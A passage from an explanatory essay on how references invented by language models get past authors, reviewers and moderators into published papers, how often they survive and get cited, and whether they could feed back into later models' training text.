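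Some academic search tools largely prevent invented references. As aarontay explains, such a tool can give each retrieved passage an identifier and have the model cite the passage by that identifier alone. Ordinary software then checks the identifier and fills in the reference from a database. The model can still misrepresent the passage.

### How machine errors return to training text

An invented reference can enter the training text of later models if an author accepts it, the paper gets published and a developer collects the paper. In a survey for *GhostCite*, 39 of 94 researchers admitted to pasting in reference details without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators.

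Peer review removes few of the rest. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. If some of the traced references were real works missing from the database, which journals have no reason to delete, the survival rate of invented ones would be lower. Corrections after publication are also rare. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers identified.

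Some invented works have also begun to collect citations. Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a growing number of titles that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) looked for invented people by searching the academic network ResearchGate for names that particular models often give to fictional characters, such as "Aris Thorne" in the case of Google's Gemini. It found 436 publication records with such names and no traceable person behind them.

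No one has yet measured how much invented references in published text affect the references a later model gives. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* and *GhostCite* both warn that future models may learn invented references, but neither trained a model to find out. aarontay doubts that these references affect models much through training, because they make up a tiny fraction of the text. One test would be whether models produce known non-existent references from before ChatGPT more often than chance would predict.

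The results on scattered errors give some support to these doubts. In *GhostCite*, models given the same request several times reproduced their invented references less consistently than their valid ones. Naser found that when at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Different models therefore seldom invent the same reference, and a later model is less likely to learn an error that appears once than one that recurs in the same form. Invented names such as "Aris Thorne" are an exception, because models produce them repeatedly.

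Copying can turn a scattered error into a consistent one. Suppose each appearance of an invented reference leads to an average of $c$ further copies. If $c$ is below 1, the expected total number of appearances is

$$1 + c + c^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-c}$$

The expected total is about 1.1 appearances if $c$ is 0.1 and 10 if $c$ is 0.9. If $c$ is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. None of these audits measured $c$, which probably varies widely, since most invented references may never be copied, while a few are copied dozens of times. Models with search can add copies without retraining, by finding a page that cites an invented reference and repeating the reference.

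Copying also makes it harder to tell who made an error. If a person copies a reference that a model invented, the baseline formula attributes the copy to the arrival of language models, although a person made the last mistake. The formula may also count it as a machine error when a model copies the wrong AugMix title, even though that title was circulating before ChatGPT.

If a model was trained only on text from before late 2022, nearly all the errors it inherited came from people or from older software, such as the scanning process that produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". A newer model can also inherit falsehoods that earlier models made up. To separate these from human mistakes, researchers need to find when each falsehood first appeared, preferably using a dated web archive, because the publication date printed on a paper may be wrong.
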